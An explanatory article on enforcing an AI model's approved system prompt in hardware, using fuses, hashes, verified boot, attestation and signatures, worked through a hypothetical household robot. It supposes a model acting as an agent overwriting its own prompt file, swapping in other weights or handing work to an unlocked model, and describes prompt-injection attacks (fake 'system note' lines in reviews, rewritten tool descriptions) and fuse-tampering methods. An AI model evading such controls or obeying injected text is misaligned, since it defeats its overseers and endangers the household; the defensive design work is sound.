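# Locking an AI model's behaviour into a device with write-once memory and hashed prompts

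## The idea and the parts it is built from

Modern phones start only software that their maker has approved. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes how this works on an iPhone. When someone switches the phone on, the main processor first runs the Boot ROM, a small program that Apple writes into the chip during fabrication and that nobody can change afterwards. The Boot ROM contains one of Apple's public keys and uses it to check that Apple signed the next program before loading it. That program in turn checks the core of the operating system. If one of these checks fails, the phone enters a recovery mode and the owner has to restore it from a computer. Even an owner who opens up the phone cannot replace the key that all the later software has to match.

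The same method could in principle govern an AI model. A deployer gives a language model its standing instructions in a system prompt, which is placed ahead of whatever the user types. A device could store a fingerprint of an approved system prompt in write-once memory, compute the fingerprint of each incoming prompt, and run the model only if the two match. This allowlist would force a behaviour, or at least the instructions for it, because the device would reject any other text. Forbidding a behaviour would instead require a blocklist, which stores fingerprints of banned prompts and allows all others. A blocklist is much weaker because a fingerprint matches only one exact text, and a banned instruction can be paraphrased in endless ways.

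No published system appears to combine all the parts that such a lock needs, but researchers have built or specified most of them separately for other purposes.

### A household robot

Suppose a company sells a household robot. A computer inside it runs a language model with 8 billion weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The system prompt, about 300 words long, contains instructions to obey the members of the household, keep out of the medicine cabinet and never unlock the front door for a stranger. The model can use a camera, two arms, the door lock and a web browser. The computer's main chip has 2,048 bits of memory that the factory can write only once.

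The write-once space is too small for the model or its prompt. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, the model takes up 128 billion bits, some 62 million times the space available. The prompt has roughly 1,800 characters of eight bits each, so it needs about 14,000 bits. A fingerprint does fit, because the widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits whatever the length of its input. The robot can hold at most eight such fingerprints.

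### What determines a model's output

What the robot's model produces at any moment depends on five things:

output = f(weights, system prompt, user text, tool results, random draw)

A check on the system prompt fixes that one input and leaves the other four free.

The system prompt is still worth locking, because it controls much of a model's behaviour. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and video games. Newsday reported that xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the prompt and promised new checks to stop staff from modifying it without review.

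But the prompt affects the robot's behaviour only through the model's weights. If someone leaves the prompt unchanged but swaps in a model retrained to ignore it, the robot will still pass every prompt check. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of mechanisms for governing models while they run, finds that retraining can remove safeguards in the weights, but that checking which model is running can catch the swap.

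User text has to stay unrestricted for the robot to be useful. That leaves room for a jailbreak, which is text from a user that gets the model to break its instructions or training. Tools can also allow prompt injection, where the model follows instructions hidden in a web page that the browser fetches. And because tools turn text into action, a bad output can operate the door lock instead of only appearing on a screen.

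A model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it picks one by a random draw. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured the effect on models of about the robot's size. Larsen kept the weights and wording unchanged, gave each model 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and had another model label every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once on 27.3% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 27.7% for Qwen3 8B. Part of this is noise in the labelling (the Llama figure was 32% with a different judge), but temperature clearly matters. Across five seeds, Llama's decision changed on 23.6% of requests at temperature 1 and on 5.1% at temperature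 0, where the software always takes the most likely token.

A model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one question on a large model at that setting gave 80 different answers. They differed because the number of requests a server handles together changes with load. That number affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums differ slightly. Fixing the order made all 1,000 answers identical but slowed processing. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42. A robot that serves one household has a steadier load than a cloud server, so its answers should vary less for this reason. Its maker could also freeze the sampling by including the temperature, the seed and the software in what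 the device checks. These measures only make answers repeatable, so a model that gives a wrong answer under those settings will keep giving it.

### The building blocks

A *hash* is the fingerprint described above. The US standards agency NIST defines a hash function as one whose output has a fixed length. For the functions it approves, it must also be infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. Changing "never unlock" to "always unlock" in the robot's prompt produces a very different 256-bit hash.

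A *digital signature* is a value that someone makes with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Apple signs the iPhone's start-up software, and the phone checks the signature. A stored hash would limit the robot to one exact prompt for life, while a stored public key would let it accept any prompt that the holder of the private key signs, including prompts written later.

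*Write-once memory* is storage whose bits can change in only one direction, such as fuses on a chip. *On Almost Signing Android Builds*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, describes the usual arrangement in Android devices, where unchangeable code reads a hash from the fuses and uses it to check a public key that comes with the start-up software. The code then uses the key to check the first program that anyone could have modified, so a few hundred bits are enough to authenticate gigabytes of software.

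The chain begins with the *root of trust*, which NIST's *roots of trust* entry defines as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". On the iPhone this is the Boot ROM, and on the robot it would be the fuses and the code that reads them. Nothing in the device checks the root of trust, so an error there undermines every later check.

A *protected environment*, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP as prominent examples. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) uses the term "confidential computing" for work done in such an area if the hardware can also prove what is running there. The robot's prompt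 check and its model would both belong in this environment.

That proof is *attestation*, a hardware-signed record of which code and data a machine has loaded. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), for example, the hardware hashes a safety filter as it loads and signs the result along with a hash of the input and the reply, so that a remote user can confirm that the filter ran. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that attestation shifts trust to the hardware vendor, and that it covers a particular model only if the operator has the model file measured along with the start-up software, which not every deployment does today. Attestation also doesn't stop anything by itself, because someone has to read the record and act on it.

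### Four adversaries

A lock that defeats one attacker may do nothing against another, so every mechanism needs testing against at least four.

The *remote user* can only send the robot words or plant them on a web page for it to read. This person has no physical access to the fuses and doesn't need it, because the user text is not locked.

The *owner* can take the robot apart at home and has unlimited time to do it. Phone makers know this adversary well. MIT PDOS's *case study* of iOS security, a set of university lecture notes, reports that many iPhone owners tried to modify the operating system just to customise their own devices. It is debatable whether the owner should count as an adversary. Android permits a more liberal design. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*, Google's Pixel phones let the owner install a key in addition to the built-in one. If a robot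 maker copied this design, the lock would no longer constrain the owner.

The *insider* works for the maker. The Grok episode is the typical example, since the employee bypassed an existing review process. A hash burned into the robot at the factory would stop that kind of overnight edit. A stored public key would stop it only if the employee had no access to the private key. Neither would help if the insider had altered the prompt before the company approved it.

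The last adversary is *the model acting as an agent*. A model with a browser and access to files might overwrite the file that holds its own prompt, download other weights, or pass a job to a second model that no lock covers. It may do this without malice, as a shortcut to finishing a task. *KNOX* (2026), a design aimed at this problem, uses software that determines which tools a job needs from the user's request alone and allows only the system calls that those tools declare. The software also attaches a hash of the weights to each output so that nobody can substitute another model unnoticed.

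### Where the idea stands

A working demonstration of one part of the idea dates from November 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a system that the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, built with the startup Mithril Security. It lets the owner of a model lease it to a customer who can run it on their own premises but cannot copy it. According to Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, a server with a protected area on an Intel processor starts up with no model in it and sends the model's owner an attestation. If the attestation is valid, the owner sends the model over an encrypted channel. Before every query, the server checks with the owner's machine that the customer has quota left, so the owner can end all use by switching that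 machine off.

The demonstration ran a medical-imaging network, COVIDNet, which has no system prompt to lock. It controlled who could use the model and how much. The Future of Life Institute said at the time that the system was not necessarily deployable, because ordinary processors were slow and certain hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. Mithril Security no longer maintains the underlying software. The off-switch also depends on a network connection, so a household robot built that way would stop working whenever its broadband failed.

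Later proposals build enforcement into the AI chips themselves and are mostly aimed at training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers reports on computing power, checks on a chip's location and licences that a chip needs to run. It lists tamper resistance as an open problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) comes closer to a lock, with a processor beside the chip that blocks forbidden operations, such as those that would take a training run past a limit.

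Ansari's September 2026 survey covers models in use. It rates the readiness of twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale, then tests each against twelve kinds of adversary: developers, deployers, users and people who retrain the model, each at three levels of resources. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms already have a commercial basis. The ratings below are the most relevant to a behavioural lock. Where a row adds up to less than twelve, the remaining cases do not apply.

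| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested inference in a protected environment | Near-term (2–3 years) | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires R&D (5–10 years) | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Signed tool calls | Deployable now | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Output filtering | Deployable now | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Rules on an agent's actions | Deployable now | 2 | 4 | 3 |

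Attested inference means running the model in a protected environment that produces proof of what it loaded. Ansari calls it near-term because the hardware is already on sale, but none of the four large cloud vendors in the survey offers it through the interface customers use to query models. Ansari thinks the obstacle is the vendors' product decisions, not missing technology.

The ratings are less encouraging for the robot than they seem, because they rest on evidence from cloud providers, and Ansari treats consumer hardware as a gap in their coverage. No mechanism rates as adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The owner of a household robot has far fewer resources, but has physical possession of the machine.

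Two other publications come closer to the whole design. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a chip that can run models but not train them, with a write-once store for the weights. It is mainly concerned with theft of the weights and presents the chip as something still to be developed. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up. For each answer, it then signs a record that links the model, the inputs, a fixed system prompt and the output. An outside verifier compares the hash with the expected one. In a lock, the device itself would compare the hash with a value that nobody can rewrite, and would not run the model if the two differed.

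## How write-once memory fixes a value and checks what a device starts

A value that nobody can rewrite needs a physical basis. Chip makers have three to choose from: mask ROM, fuses and antifuses.

### ROM, fuses and antifuses

Mask ROM is read-only memory built into the chip's wiring. A factory prints a chip layer by layer through stencils called masks, and the pattern on a mask sets each bit of the ROM to 0 or 1. *A Flexible, Field-programmable ROM Replacement* (Lipman and Humes, 2010) describes mask ROM as a cheap way to store large amounts of code that nobody can change once the factory has processed the wafer. That suits fixed start-up code, but every chip from one set of masks has the same contents. Apple can put its public key there because it designs the chip for its own phones. A robot maker that buys chips from another company can't, so it needs memory that it can write after the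 chip is made.

A fuse is a narrow conducting link. Choe (2018), of the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, explains that programming a fuse means forcing a dense current through the link, which makes its resistance much higher. The current pushes metal atoms along the link, and a sensing circuit can detect whether the link is broken or intact. According to Synopsys' *Scalability, Security and Reliability with One-Time Programmable Non-Volatile Memory*, the same movement of atoms can later reconnect a broken link and change the stored data. Synopsys has a reason to stress this fault because it sells designs for antifuse memory, which competes with fuses. The fault would still be serious for the robot, which would reject its approved prompt if one bit of the stored hash reverted. Designers can guard against this by storing each bit twice or adding error-correcting bits.

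An antifuse memory cell contains a very thin layer of insulating oxide. A high voltage punctures the layer and leaves a permanent conducting path. Synopsys' *Achieving Reliable and Secure SoC Designs with Advanced OTP IP* describes a memory in which each cell is 0 when the chip is new and 1 once programmed. In *A 16Kb Antifuse One-Time-Programmable Memory*, Chou, Li and colleagues report an array of about 16,000 bits on a 5-nanometre chip. A device can write to this array after leaving the factory, and the array keeps its data for ten years at 125°C.

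Only the chip maker decides what goes into mask ROM, but several parties can write fuses and antifuses in turn. The *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, from the industry group CHIPS Alliance, describes one such sequence. Caliptra is the group's open design for a root of trust inside a larger chip. In a new chip, every fuse bit is zero. Testers first write the tokens that control later access to the chip. In the manufacturing stage, they add the hashes of the start-up keys and the seed of a secret unique to that chip. A few fields can still be written after the sale, including version counters and the bits that cancel a compromised key. The chip also records its current stage in fuses, so nobody can move it back from production to manufacturing.

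NVIDIA's Jetson modules are small computers that manufacturers build into robots and other machines. These manufacturers burn the modules' fuses themselves. NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning* describes how a manufacturer gets a key from NVIDIA, prepares a protected file of fuse values at a secure site and uses the file on the factory floor. A robot's maker could write its own hash in the same way.

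### What goes into the fuses

Write-once memory is small, so designers reserve it for values on which the rest of the device depends. The ROM specification in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* includes these:

| Value in the fuses | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the manufacturer's public keys | 384 | Checks the keys that come with the firmware |
| Seed of the device's unique secret | 512 | Gives each chip its own identity |
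| Firmware security version | 128 | Blocks old, vulnerable firmware |
| Revocation bits for one type of key | 4 or 32 | Cancels individual keys |
| Hash of the factory debug token | 512 | Controls access to the debug port |

Microchip's *Holding Registers* gives a similar list for another chip, including a 384-bit start-up key and a 255-bit counter that stops the chip from returning to old firmware. Some designs combine fuses with fixed circuitry. In OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the chip derives its keys from several values, including a secret in its logic gates, a secret the manufacturer writes into one-time memory and a hash of the ROM. A chip with an altered ROM would therefore derive different keys.

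A well-run website keeps only a hash of each password. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Caliptra's debug port works the same way. An engineer sends a 256-bit token, the ROM code computes its SHA-512 hash, and the port opens only if the result matches the hash stored in the fuses. Someone who reads the fuses cannot recover the token from the hash.

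The robot would make the same comparison with its prompt. Unlike a password, the prompt can be public, so the robot stores a hash mainly to save space. Thieves who steal password hashes guess likely passwords and hash each one until they find a match, but an attacker who guessed the robot's prompt this way would learn only the approved prompt. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, by Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, shows that attackers can read antifuses that vendors had called highly secure. This part of the lock would still work, because the stored hash needs protection against changes but not against reading.

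*RTFM* (2024), a study of the difficulties device platforms create for developers, reproduces the instructions for protecting the key hash on the ESP32-S2, a cheap microcontroller. The device maker must set the hash's write-protection bit but leave its read-protection bit unset. If someone sets read protection by mistake, the start-up software reads the hash as all zeros and every signature check fails.

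### Verified start-up, step by step

For the robot, a complete chain from the fuses to the model would run as follows:

1. The processor runs the code in ROM. This code hashes the public keys that come with the firmware and compares the result with the fuses. If they differ, the robot does not start.
2. The ROM code uses one of these keys to check the signature on a short header. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, and the table contains the hash of each firmware file.
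3. The firmware checks the bootloader, which is the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then checks the kernel, the operating system's core.
4. The kernel checks the hardware drivers and the application that runs the model.
5. The application hashes the prompt file and the weights file, compares both hashes with an approved list, and loads the model only if both match.

The key check and the signed header come from Caliptra. Its manufacturer signs only the header because the hashes beneath it cover everything else, so one signature check is enough for any number of files. The approved list for the prompt and weights could work the same way. If someone changed one word of the prompt, its hash would no longer match the list, and changing the list as well would make the signature check fail.

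The checks in the middle of the chain are ordinary practice on servers. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the firmware checks the bootloader's signature, after which similar checks cover the kernel and drivers. *Towards Runtime Customizable Trusted Execution Environment on FPGA-SoC* (2023) describes a longer chain that starts in two fixed ROMs, passes through a first loader and several layers of firmware, and ends with a hash of a Linux kernel and its file system. The same hash would cover a prompt file stored in that file system. During the experiment, the researchers kept the encryption key in rewritable, battery-backed memory because a fuse can be written only once.

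A gap anywhere in the chain leaves everything after it unchecked. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the fuse-based part of a Jetson's chain ends at the bootloader. The bootloader then uses a separate set of keys, under a scheme that the device maker has to turn on separately. A robot maker who burned the fuses but forgot this step would ship a robot with a verified bootloader and an operating system that anyone could replace with one that loads any prompt.

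These checks also happen only when the robot starts. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that hardware in NVIDIA's GPUs prevents changes to the firmware between loading and the next reset. A prompt in ordinary memory has no such protection, and a model with access to the robot's files and processes might alter it after start-up, so the robot would have to check the prompt each time it used the model.

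### Why the device stores a hash and not the model

The robot's model takes up 128 billion bits, 500 million times the size of its 256-bit hash. Storing the model in antifuses would take about 7.8 million arrays like the one Chou and colleagues describe. Mask ROM is denser, and a designer could build the weights into it, but a new model would then need a new chip.

The prompt is about 14,000 bits, so it would fit in one of those arrays, and the robot could then compare the text itself, character by character, without a hash. But this would take seven times the write-once memory the robot has, and the maker could never approve a prompt longer than the array can hold.

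The robot's 2,048 bits hold only eight hashes, but it can approve more than eight files because one hash can cover a list of other hashes. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor module, for example, supports 16 public keys but needs only one fuse value for them, the hash of all 16 key hashes. The robot could likewise keep a list of a thousand approved prompts on an ordinary disk and store only the list's hash in its fuses. Any edit to the list would change its hash. The maker therefore has to settle the list before burning the fuse, unless the fuse holds the hash of a public key and the maker signs each new list.

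### Bits that can still change

Each fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so setting more bits can still change a stored value. In NVIDIA's example, a fuse with the value 1 (binary 001) can become 3 (011) or 5 (101) but never 4 (100), because its last bit would have to return to 0.

Suppose nothing else protects the robot's stored hash, and an attacker wants the robot to accept a malicious prompt. The attacker can burn any 0 in the stored hash into a 1, but cannot change a 1 back into a 0. They can therefore write many variants of the malicious prompt, changing a word or a space each time, and look for one whose hash has a 1 everywhere the stored hash does. If the stored hash were only four bits long, say 0101, four of the 16 possible hashes would work: 0101, 0111, 1101 and 1111.

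Each bit of a good hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the stored hash contains *k* ones, the chance that a given variant works is:

P = (1/2)^k

A 256-bit hash contains about 128 ones. An attacker who can burn extra bits needs a prompt whose hash has ones in all the same positions. The chance is about 2^-128 per attempt, so this takes around 2^128 attempts. If the attacker couldn't burn extra bits, they would need a prompt with exactly the stored hash, which takes around 2^256 attempts. The same calculation applies if the fuses hold the hash of a public key, except that the attacker generates keys instead of prompts.

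Even the smaller number of attempts, 2^128, would take about 11 billion years at 10^21 hashes a second. Hashes with fewer ones are weaker, and about one in fifty has fewer than 112. With exactly 112 ones, the same search would take about 165,000 years, which is still too long for a practical attack.

This becomes dangerous when the hash is short. A maker with too few fuses might keep only the first 128 bits of the hash, which would normally be enough to stop someone from finding a matching prompt. But only about 64 of those bits are ones, and finding a prompt whose hash matches them takes about 2^64 attempts. A well-funded attacker could make that many in about seven months, at a trillion hashes a second.

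The factory can prevent this by using nine more bits to store the number of zeros in the hash, a method called a Berger code. Burning a 0 into a 1 in the hash lowers its number of zeros, while burning bits in the stored count can only raise the count, so the two can't match after tampering. If the start-up code checks the count, an attacker again needs 2^256 attempts for a full-length hash.

### Lock bits and empty slots

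An attacker doesn't need this arithmetic if the robot has an empty slot. Suppose the maker has used one of the eight slots and left the other seven at zero. Any hash can go into a slot of zeros, so if the start-up code accepts a match with any slot, the attacker only has to hash the malicious prompt once and burn the result into an empty slot. A count of zeros doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can write the correct count alongside the new hash.

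Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, studied AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, the first to offer SEV-SNP, a widely used kind of protected environment. AMD had blocked software from reading the most sensitive fuses but had not properly blocked it from writing to them. After getting their own code to run on the chip's security processor, Shen and Qin could burn in their own public key, and the processor would then run any firmware they chose. This exposed the secret behind the processor's attestation keys, which let them forge attestations for any firmware version. The whole attack ran in software, so someone who took control of the software running a machine could use a similar attack against a behavioural lock without physical access.

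The usual defence is a lock bit, which is itself a fuse. Once it is set, nobody can unset it, and the hardware blocks further writes to the fuses it covers. Caliptra locks fuses in sections. The factory locks a section by writing its hash into a field beside it. The lock lasts for the life of the device, although the owner can wipe some sections when retiring the chip. A lock keeps out new hashes and also prevents sabotage. Without one, an attacker could burn a single extra bit into the stored hash and make the robot permanently reject its approved prompt.

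A device maker who sets only the main security fuse could leave a prompt hash open to change. On Jetson modules, this fuse, called SecurityMode, blocks most later writes, but NVIDIA notes that some of the fuses set aside for the device maker remain writable. Those fuses are the natural place for a prompt hash. In an older release, NVIDIA states that they stay writable until someone burns a separate lock bit. Each lock bit on one early module covered only 32 fuses, so a 256-bit hash would need eight lock bits.

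Setting the lock can also fail. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Unable to burn SecurityMode fuse on Jetson Orin NX*, a user reports that the key fuses burned correctly but the SecurityMode fuse stayed unset, even though the commands ran to completion. This is one user's account and may reflect a setup mistake, but it's a good reason for a factory to read back every lock bit before a robot ships. The factory also has to write the hash before setting the lock, because an empty slot can never be filled once it is locked.

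### What AI chips offer today

The chips that run large models already contain the lower part of this chain. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have an identity key in their fuses and run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the startup sequence. A small security processor starts from ROM as soon as the GPU has power. The computer's driver then sends it the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which checks and loads the GPU's main management software.

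Other AI hardware has similar protections. Google's TPU v5p relies on a security chip called Titan, according to dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026). NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protected computing across all 72 GPUs in a rack.

These start-up checks cover only firmware. The weights and the prompt are loaded later as ordinary data, and the GPU processes whatever it receives. Someone who wanted a Hopper GPU to run only approved weights would have to put the check into software on the main processor or persuade NVIDIA to add it to the firmware, since the GPU runs only NVIDIA's firmware.

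Caliptra gives the company that deploys the chip more control. CHIPS Alliance's main specification, also titled *Caliptra*, covers GPUs and other data-centre chips and allows optional fuses for the hash of an owner's public key. Once that hash is burned in, the chip starts only firmware that both the manufacturer and the owner have signed. A robot maker could act as the owner by burning in its own key hash before the sale, and could then require firmware that checks the prompt. However, Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package, and NVIDIA's excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Both designs are meant for data centres, where strangers rarely get hold of the hardware.

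O'Gara and colleagues set a higher standard for memory on AI chips. They want it to keep its values without power, resist deliberate tampering, and ideally let only one chosen component, such as a protected environment, read or write it. They think the configuration storage on ordinary chips nearly meets these requirements, but that governing AI would require more frequent rewriting and stricter security.

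The need for rewriting matters less for the robot, because a prompt hash that never changes suits write-once memory much better than values that change often, such as the licences and running totals of computation that O'Gara and colleagues have in mind. They mention burning one fuse per event to keep a count that nobody can lower, but consider this practical only for rare events such as activating a licence.

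Stricter security is harder to achieve. O'Gara and colleagues point out that engineers designed the existing components against other threats, and that the components would become much bigger targets once they controlled what people could do with AI. Much of the research on protecting them concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use little power, whereas a data-centre AI chip draws hundreds of watts. They raise the option of putting standard flash memory in a secure enclosure and filtering its power supply, so that an attacker cannot corrupt a value by disturbing the voltage. An enclosure around the AI chip would also have to let heat out without giving an attacker a way in. A household robot's computer runs cooler than a data-centre GPU, so more of the research on smart cards and microcontrollers may apply to it.

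## Forcing an approved prompt by checking its hash

Once the factory has locked the approved hash into the fuses, the robot's software has to compare every prompt with it before running the model. For a prompt *p*, user text *u* and stored hash *h*, the rule is:

run the model on *p* followed by *u* only if SHA-256(*p*) = *h*

A hash depends on the exact bytes of a file, and two files that look the same on a screen can contain different bytes. Windows programs often end a line with two characters where Linux programs use one, and "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Either difference would make the robot reject a prompt whose wording had not changed. The maker therefore has to choose one standard form and convert every prompt to it. *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) describes a scheme for signing each piece of a prompt. It specifies UTF-8, the most common text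 encoding, and puts the labels on each piece in alphabetical order without extra spaces.

The robot's software would then work as follows:

1. Copy the prompt file from the disk into protected memory.
2. Convert the copy to the standard form.
3. Hash the result.
4. Compare the hash with the one in the fuses. If they differ, stop and report an error.
5. Put the same bytes at the start of the model's input, add the user's text after them and run the model.

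Checking the prompt's hash takes almost no time. Peh's procedure also creates signatures and parses labels, yet it added only 2.24 milliseconds to requests that took about five seconds each.

### Gaps around the check

Steps 3 and 5 have to use the same copy of the prompt. If the robot hashed the file on its disk and then reopened the file to build the model's input, a program could swap in a malicious prompt between the two reads, even though the hash check worked correctly. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* closes it by hashing the copy already in protected memory. The same precaution should cover cached results. To save time, software often processes a system prompt once and reuses the intermediate numbers in later conversations. Someone who altered those numbers could change the model's instructions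 while the text still matched its hash.

A second gap is that the model receives the system prompt and the user's text as one sequence of tokens. Special marker tokens usually separate the two, and the robot's software can stop users from entering those markers, but not from imitating a system prompt in ordinary words. Peh told Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate restaurant reviews from 1 to 5. Some of the reviews ended with a fake end-of-review line and a "system note" containing an instruction to give a rating of 100. With no defence in place, 260 of 300 attempts succeeded. A hash check would have passed every time, because the real instructions were intact.

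The model also needs a description of what each tool does and when to use it. Someone could change the robot's behaviour without touching the system prompt by rewriting the door lock's description to say that it is for anyone who claims to live in the house. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) recommends that developers sign tool definitions and never alter a published version. It adds that a signature shows where a tool came from but not how people will use it, so an attacker can still misuse a properly signed tool that deletes files.

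The robot can hash its tool descriptions together with the prompt, provided it also hashes the length of each part. If it hashed only the joined text, an attacker could move the last sentence of the prompt, "Never unlock the front door for a stranger", to the start of the first tool's description. The joined text and its hash would stay the same, but the rule would no longer be part of the system prompt.

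Memory is harder to cover because it changes as the robot is used, so the factory can't hash it in advance. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* explains that language models don't remember past conversations on their own, so developers add a separate module that retrieves earlier exchanges and feeds them back to the model. The robot could sign each memory with its own key and reject any without a valid signature, which would stop an outsider from planting memories on the disk. But if the robot read a malicious web page and saved a note about it, that note would also have a valid signature. RAND advises disabling, encrypting or deleting stored memory when the system no longer needs it.

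### One hash, a signature or a tree

If the fuses hold only a single hash, a mistake in the approved prompt can't be corrected for the life of the robot. Storing a public key instead lets the maker sign a corrected prompt. In Ed25519, the signature scheme that Peh uses, a public key takes up 256 bits in the fuses, the same as a hash, and each signature adds 64 bytes to a prompt.

A hash tree lets the robot accept a large but fixed set of prompts. Suppose the maker approves 1,024 prompts for different languages, countries and household types. The maker hashes each prompt, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. Each further round halves the number, so one hash remains after ten rounds in total. The factory burns this hash, called the root, into the fuses.

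To check one prompt, the robot doesn't need the other 1,023. It hashes the prompt, joins the result to the neighbouring hash and hashes the pair. It then joins that result to its own neighbour one level up, and continues until it reaches the top and can compare its answer with the root. The neighbours form the proof that the prompt belongs to the set. For *N* prompts, the size of the proof is:

256 × log₂ *N* bits

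With 1,024 prompts, this comes to ten hashes, or 320 bytes. Each doubling of the set adds one hash, so a set of about a million prompts needs 640 bytes.

The robot must accept only proofs with exactly ten neighbours. At the bottom of the tree, each pair of hashes is joined into a 64-byte string, and the hash of that string is also in the tree. An attacker could therefore present the string as a prompt, with a proof of only nine neighbours. If the robot accepted shorter proofs, it would accept this string, and the model would run with gibberish in place of its instructions.

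| What the fuses hold | Size in the fuses | Data needed for each check | Prompts accepted | New prompts after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of one prompt | 256 bits | None | 1 | No |
| Hash of a full list | 256 bits | 32,768 bytes | 1,024 | No |
| Root of a hash tree | 256 bits | 320 bytes | 1,024 | No |
| Public key | 256 bits | 64 bytes | No limit | Yes |

A tree is hardly worth using for the robot, because a full list of 1,024 hashes takes up only 32 kilobytes. It makes more sense for millions of prompts, or for prompts that belong to different companies that want to keep them private. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses a tree for a similar purpose. It combines the results of several parties into a tree, signs only the root and gives each party the few hashes it needs to check its own result. Random data mixed into each entry stops the parties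 from guessing what the other entries contain.

Whichever method the maker uses, a check that accepts many prompts is only as strict as the most permissive of them. Suppose one of the 1,024 approved prompts is a factory test prompt that lets a technician operate the door lock freely. Anyone who can write to the robot's disk could replace the household prompt with the test prompt, and the check would pass. Test prompts therefore need a separate key or root that robots sold to customers don't accept.

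### Templates and complete prompts

None of these locks restricts what the user types, but a maker could do that too by accepting only requests that fit an approved pattern. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this idea "prompt templates". A template is a sequence in which each item is either a fixed token or a blank. The paper's examples for an email assistant include "Please schedule a meeting with [Attendees] for [Date] at [Time]." A second model can read whatever the user types and choose the closest template. It may choose badly, but it can only choose from templates the designer has approved.

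The security this gives depends on what the blanks can contain. If a blank accepts any text, an attacker can fill it with new instructions. Glukhov and colleagues suggest storing the contents of the blanks outside the model, so that it works only with their names, and passing the contents directly to tools that can't interpret data as instructions. A designer can also restrict each blank to a short list. For example, "Bring [object] to [room]" with 50 objects and eight rooms gives 400 possible commands, few enough for the maker to test them all.

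This makes the robot much less useful. It could fetch a cup from the kitchen, but "find whatever I was reading last night" fits no template. Glukhov and colleagues propose collecting templates by grouping large numbers of real requests. That would cover common requests but miss unusual ones, which are a large part of why people want a language model instead of a set of buttons.

The strictest option allows no blanks and runs the model only on complete prompts from the list. As Glukhov and colleagues point out, if the model's sampling is also fixed, the designer can compute every answer in advance and replace the model with a lookup table. For 1,024 prompts with answers of 2,000 characters, the table would need about 2 megabytes, while the robot's model needs 16 gigabytes. The table can't be jailbroken or respond to anything new. For a robot with a camera, the designer couldn't predict every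 answer, because the image would differ each time and might contain written instructions.

### Authenticating text that changes

Another approach lets users write freely but marks who wrote the text. *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) replaces sensitive commands with secret words. When an authorised user asks the assistant to delete a file, a first model changes "delete" to "toeowx". A second model issues the real deletion command only when it receives that word, so an email that says "delete everything" has no effect. In Suo's tests, no attack got through. Legitimate commands worked every time on a version built with GPT-4, but only 73% to 100% of the time on a small retrained model, depending on the type of request. Despite the name, the secret word is closer to a password than to a digital signature, since anyone who sees it once can reuse it.

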